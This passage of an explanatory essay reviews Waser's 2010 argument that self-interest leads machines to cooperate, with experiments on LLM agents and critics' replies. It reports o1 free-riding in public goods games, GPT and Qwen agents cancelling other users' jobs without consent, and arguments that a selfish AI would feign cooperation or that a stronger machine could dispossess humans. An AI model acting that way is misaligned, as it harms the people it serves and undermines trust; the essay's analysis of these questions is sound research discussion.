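A single round is a poor test of foresight, so these results count less against Waser than they may seem to. Keeping the points always earns a player 100 more than giving them, whatever the other player does. The prompt left future interaction "uncertain", so a model that assumed it would never meet its partner again could keep the points without misjudging its own interest. If the game did repeat and the other player punished betrayal by never giving again, the payoffs would be 300 for exploiting, 200 for mutual giving and 100 in each round after a betrayal. The threshold would then be (300 − 200) / (300 − 100) = 0.5, the same as in the first illustration above.

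Li and Shirado also had groups of four play the public goods game for ten rounds, again without telling the models that it would repeat. After each round, the models saw what the others had done. This setup is closer to what Waser had in mind. A player who holds back while the other three contribute gets 250 points instead of 200, but gets only 100 per round if everyone then stops contributing. Faced with that punishment, a player does at least as well by cooperating if it gives each round at least (250 − 200) / (250 − 100), or one third, of the weight it gives the round before. Groups of only o1 nevertheless contributed just 20% of the time or so throughout. They earned 740 points on average, compared with 3,932 for groups of GPT-4o.

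In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on their contributions. GPT-4o then contributed less as the rounds went on, and groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall. So Waser was right that exploitation can eventually hurt the exploiter. But o1 did not adjust in time to prevent its group's losses, although it contributed somewhat more when it played alongside GPT-4o.

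The effect of reasoning also varied widely between companies. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated in all 100 prisoner's dilemma trials without extended reasoning and in 96 with it, while DeepSeek's V3 cooperated in only 3 even without it. How developers train a model may therefore matter at least as much as whether it reasons. The Claude result fits Waser's hope for a cooperative disposition that survives deliberation, but it comes from a few short games for points that were worth nothing to the model. All these models are also much less capable than those of late 2026.

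In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) used newer models and more realistic tasks to study what happens when several people each send their own agent to deal with a shared resource. Across 77 scenarios, they compared teams of such agents with a coordinator, a single agent that served everyone. In one group of scenarios, between 4 and 16 researchers had to share an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible value, while the coordinator achieved 64%. For the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%.

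Greed explains only part of this. As teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Some GPT and Qwen agents behaved somewhat like Omohundro's robot, cancelling or shrinking other people's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, though Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more total value than runs of the same scenario without it. An agent can raise the group's score at the expense of one of its members, and Waser's phrase "optimal for all" leaves unclear whether that would count as optimal.

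The coordinator's success is only weak evidence against Waser's claim that many minds do better than one, because the agents in a team were copies of the same model and so lacked the diversity his argument depends on. The researchers also didn't set out to vary how intelligent the agents were, or give one of them enough power to ignore the rest. The agents were working for their users and had no survival or resources of their own to protect. We therefore can't infer from the study whether a dominant machine would find cooperation worthwhile.

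It is more informative about how agents get from wanting to cooperate to actually cooperating. When agents placed a group order or booking, a teammate had nearly always sent them the relevant request, but they often committed before the message reached them. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed cases and blocked agents from checking out until they had read all pending messages. Opus 5 teams then honoured the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% in a rerun without the block. In a simulated clinic, where agents had to find urgent appointments in a full calendar, explicit instructions on booking and on acting on information from other callers raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%. The coordinator's success rate without those instructions was 84.3%.

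## How was the paper received, and what became of its ideas?

Few people seem to have responded to the 2010 paper. Those who took Waser seriously usually answered his other texts, especially the 2008 reply to Omohundro. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), a survey of ways to make AGI safe, Sotala and Yampolskiy cite more than 300 works. They discuss Waser's papers from 2008, 2009 and 2011 but not the one from 2010. Waser also did not cite it in his 2014 paper on the seed self, which covers much of the same material.

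### Citations of the 2010 paper

Bill Hibbard's *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, a 2012 paper for the same conference series, cites Waser's paper twice. The first citation is in a list of work on the ethical design of AI, alongside papers by Yudkowsky, Omohundro, Goertzel and Hibbard himself. Hibbard calls much of this work "closely reasoned but not mathematical". That description fits Waser's work, since his moral score still had no weights in 2014.

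Hibbard also counts Waser among those who want machines to share human values, so that taking resources from people would go against a machine's own motives. He objects, drawing on Muehlhauser and Helm's review of the psychology, that people can't write down their values accurately and that the errors could lead a machine to do harm. The objection applies only partly to Waser, because his top goal is not a list of human values. But somebody still has to decide what counts as best for everyone and which emotions to copy, and could make the same errors in those decisions.

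Hibbard wanted machines to learn values statistically, much as translation programs improved once they learned from large samples of real language instead of linguists' rules. But learning human values takes a powerful AI, and making a powerful AI safe takes knowledge of human values. Hibbard's way out is to divide the work between two agents. The first only builds a model of the world and the people in it. It cannot act, so separate human-level AIs talk to people while it watches. The second agent does act, and it judges a possible future by having the modelled people explore it and score it between 0 and 1. If their scores are u₁ to uₙ, the value of that future is

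(f(u₁) + … + f(uₙ)) / n

where f rises with the score but more and more slowly, so that the agent gains most by helping those who are worst off.

This answers a question Waser left open, how to weigh one person's interests against another's, but the answer depends on the choice of f. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one plan gives three people scores of 0.25 each and another gives them 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. With f(u) = 1 − (1 − u)², the second plan rates higher, by 0.46 to 0.44. With f(u) = 1 − (1 − u)⁴, the first rates higher, by 0.68 to 0.64. The designers still have to decide which curve is fair. The formula also has no term for the machine. Hibbard treats the utility function as the machine's entire motivation, so on that view the machine has no separate interests to include.

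The other paper that cites it is Waser's own *A Myriad of Automation Serving a Unified Reflective Safe/Moral Will* (2013), a two-page symposium paper that turns the hierarchy into a pyramid. At the base, many different schemes represent the world as closely as possible. In the middle is a toolbox of cooperating processes, and at the top is a single system for goals, values and priorities. Waser would give the machine fixed points of pleasure, pain, curiosity and dissonance resembling people's innate ones. He cites the 2010 paper in support of giving machines "the same moral sense and safe motivational system that humans have".

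That goes further than the 2010 abstract, which draws lessons from humans and simpler animals but does not call human motivation safe. Human motivation isn't obviously safe, since, as Sotala and Yampolskiy point out, people have a long record of abusing power and fairly small injuries can greatly change how they behave.

### Responses to Waser's wider position

In 2012, Goertzel and Joel Pitt wrote that Waser considered Friendly AI "essentially inevitable", and contrasted him with Hugo de Garis, who thought there was almost no chance that a vastly superhuman mind would care about human benefit. The contrast is a little too simple. Goertzel and Pitt were summarising Waser's 2008 paper, and in 2010 he was designing emotions to keep a machine safe despite error and sabotage, which would be unnecessary if he thought every machine would be safe. His 2008 and 2010 positions are compatible if "inevitable"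 describes only mature machines, and his 2014 concession that an immature one could do harm suggests that he believed this.

Sotala and Yampolskiy are more careful. They mention the argument that superior intelligence inevitably leads to more moral behaviour, but add that people who make arguments like Waser's still think AGI risk deserves concern.

Sotala and Yampolskiy sort proposals by type, so they judge the two halves of Waser's design separately. They put his argument about cooperation under "evolutionary invariants", meaning traits that would survive competition between machines and also lead them to treat people well. J. Storrs Hall, whom they discuss under the same heading, gives another reason for machines to have interests of their own, because a community can't easily punish or reward a machine that has none. Sotala and Yampolskiy also describe Waser's 2011 principle of "rational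 universal benevolence", which lets a machine form its own goals as long as it cooperates and does not force others into lives they would reject.

Sotala and Yampolskiy don't think this would work, because a selfish agent does best by *appearing* cooperative and cheating when it can get away with it. Like Fox and Shulman, they doubt that a much stronger machine would have reason to treat people well. They cite psychological research showing that people who feel powerful tend to value the less powerful less, ignore social norms more, and feel less distress at others' suffering. A designer could try to leave these tendencies out of a machine, but they are awkward for Waser's argument because he used humans as his proof that goal-seeking minds can be social. Sotala and Yampolskiy conclude that evolutionary invariants might not even ensure human survival.

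They view the other half of Waser's approach more favourably. They describe his 2009 proposal to copy the human model as closely as possible, and they rank human-like architectures with value learning as the most promising long-term approaches. Their main reservation is that human minds are messy. If good behaviour depends on many interacting processes, it is hard to tell whether an upgrade has preserved it. Less human-like designs might also produce more capable machines, which could then outcompete the human-like ones. On this assessment, the built-in emotions at the bottom of Waser's hierarchy are more promising than the argument from self-interest that supports the top.

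### The LessWrong exchanges

Waser got blunter replies on LessWrong, a forum where many of Yudkowsky's readers gathered. In a 2010 post, *Waser’s 3 Goals of Morality*, he proposed three rules in the spirit of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics:

1. Don't be selfish.
2. Don't be short-sighted or over-optimise.
3. Do as much as possible to advance every conscious, willed goal, counting your own and other people's equally and valuing diversity as much as numbers.

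Waser argued that CEV leads to these rules. In his account, people want to achieve their own goals, but they also recognise that they are social, that ethics is the community's most rational way to advance everyone's goals, and that the community should punish people who behave unethically, if only by refusing to help them. So they decide to be ethical to get help and avoid interference. Waser claimed that programmers could create a Friendly AI by translating this into the three goals and putting them into Yudkowsky's goal architecture.

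The people in this argument are ethical because it brings help and prevents interference, but the translation drops that condition, and the first rule forbids selfishness whether or not the machine gets those benefits. A machine that needed no help and feared no interference could accept every step of the argument and still have no reason to adopt the rule. Under CEV, people could want the machine to follow the rule anyway, but the rule would then depend on their wishes rather than on the machine's self-interest.

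One reader called the proposal "much too confused to program an AI with" and could not see what "don't over-optimise" meant, apart from failing to improve things that should be improved. Waser gave the examples of someone who pursues money at the expense of happiness and of simulations that run normally for a while, then shoot off to extreme values because a minor detail is missing. The reply was that the money-seeker is optimising the wrong thing, and that an AI with Waser's rule would just waste some money to avoid having too much. Eventually a reader suggested telling the machine to optimise its top-level goal, which Waser called "clear, concise, and helpful".

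He probably conceded too much. In his simulation example, the goal itself may lack the detail, in which case optimising it harder makes things worse. The rule was too vague to program, but it pointed to a real problem that the replacement doesn't address.

Another dispute was about whether intelligence brings empathy. In comments gathered under *SIAI, Yudkowsky, Friendly AI, CEV, and Morality*, Waser argued that a mind can't become very intelligent without empathy because lacking it would be too great a handicap. A reader asked how much empathy he had for an *E. coli* bacterium. Waser replied that he had none because he couldn't play positive-sum games with one. The reader answered that a powerful enough machine couldn't play them with people either, since it could make any humans it needed or replace them with something more efficient. Waser suggested that cooperating with humans might still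 take fewer resources, and that the machine might treat weaker beings well so that a stronger one would do the same for it.

Someone then raised comparative advantage, the economic principle that even a party that is better at everything can gain from trade, because it can't do everything at once. Others replied that the principle only compares trading with people to ignoring them, and that a machine could also take what they have. Suppose it gains 10 from trading with a town, nothing from ignoring it, and 50 from turning the town's land and materials into more machines. Trading is better for the machine than ignoring the town, but destroying the town is better still. Sotala and Yampolskiy give a historical parallel. Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. The horses could have kept working at some wage, but that wage no longer covered their feed.

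Waser and his critics also disagreed about how complicated a safe goal has to be. Waser suggested that a few simple laws, or even one, might underlie ethics, just as a very simple formula generates the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate shape. He said that Yudkowsky had offered no rational argument against this. Sotala and Yampolskiy think the evidence favours complexity. They cite Yudkowsky's example of a machine that has learned human values except our liking for novelty, and so might fill the solar system with minds that repeat one very satisfying experience forever.

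This example only partly applies to Waser's third goal, which refers to whatever people want without listing it. If they want novelty, novelty counts. But a machine that counts fulfilled goals has a reason to make people easier to please. Hibbard prevents this by scoring each possible future according to the values people hold now, not those they would hold in that future. So a short rule can refer to complicated values, but designers need further rules to stop the machine from changing those values to make them easier to satisfy.

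Waser complained that downvotes were pushing his posts below the threshold for display, which he called "a very effective censoring mechanism". Other readers told him that clarity was the writer's responsibility and that he was posting too much, and one threatened to ban him. The voting did make his posts harder to find, but several people had answered his arguments in detail, and he thanked some of them. Readers' refusal to engage therefore doesn't fully explain his reception.

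### Waser's later work

In 2010 Waser expected CEV and Yudkowsky's goal architecture to lead to a Friendly AI if people accepted his own account of what CEV would produce. By 2014 he rejected both. He objected that CEV serves only humanity, and that Yudkowsky wanted the machine to work out what Friendliness is without violating it in the meantime. He thought this second idea invited disaster, and wondered whether it was a ruse to halt work on machine intelligence until somebody solved an impossible problem.

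He gave no evidence of a ruse, but the difficulty is real. Sotala and Yampolskiy likewise warn that a machine could do vast damage before it learned what it was doing wrong. Hibbard's first agent avoids this danger by learning before anything can act on what it has learned, but it relies on human-level AIs that are already safe enough to talk to everyone.

Waser's criticism appeared in the papers of *Implementing Selves with Safe Motivational Systems and Self-Improvement*, a 2014 symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The symposium's list of ten papers includes one by Mark and Morgan Waser, as well as others on evaluation schemes for safe AGIs, reward engineering in reinforcement learning, and supposed fallacies in the theory of AI motivation. Safety was a minority interest at AGI-10 and had its own symposium four years later, though that is no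 evidence that the 2010 paper was the reason.

Waser's 2014 method of scoring actions grew out of his 2011 attempt to quantify eudaimonia, the Greek term for living well. The earlier version was meant to measure how well an agent was living rather than how it affected others. Waser thought the later method could also explain why political groups disagree about morality, but his 2014 paper contains no worked examples of scoring.

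Suppose a rule that everyone must attend a weekly village meeting reduces each person's self-improvement by 3 points and adds 2 points of community. People who weigh the two equally will score the rule at −1 and reject it, while people who give community double weight will score it at +1 and accept it. The method describes their disagreement well, but it doesn't determine whose weights a machine should use when deciding whether to enforce the rule.

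In 2016 Waser and David Kelley published a paper on the Independent Core Observer Model, a cognitive architecture in which emotion-like states drive a system's choices. The model continues the part of the 2010 design that Sotala and Yampolskiy found more promising. Their reservation about human-like minds also applies to it, because changing one part of such a system can alter how all its emotions combine.
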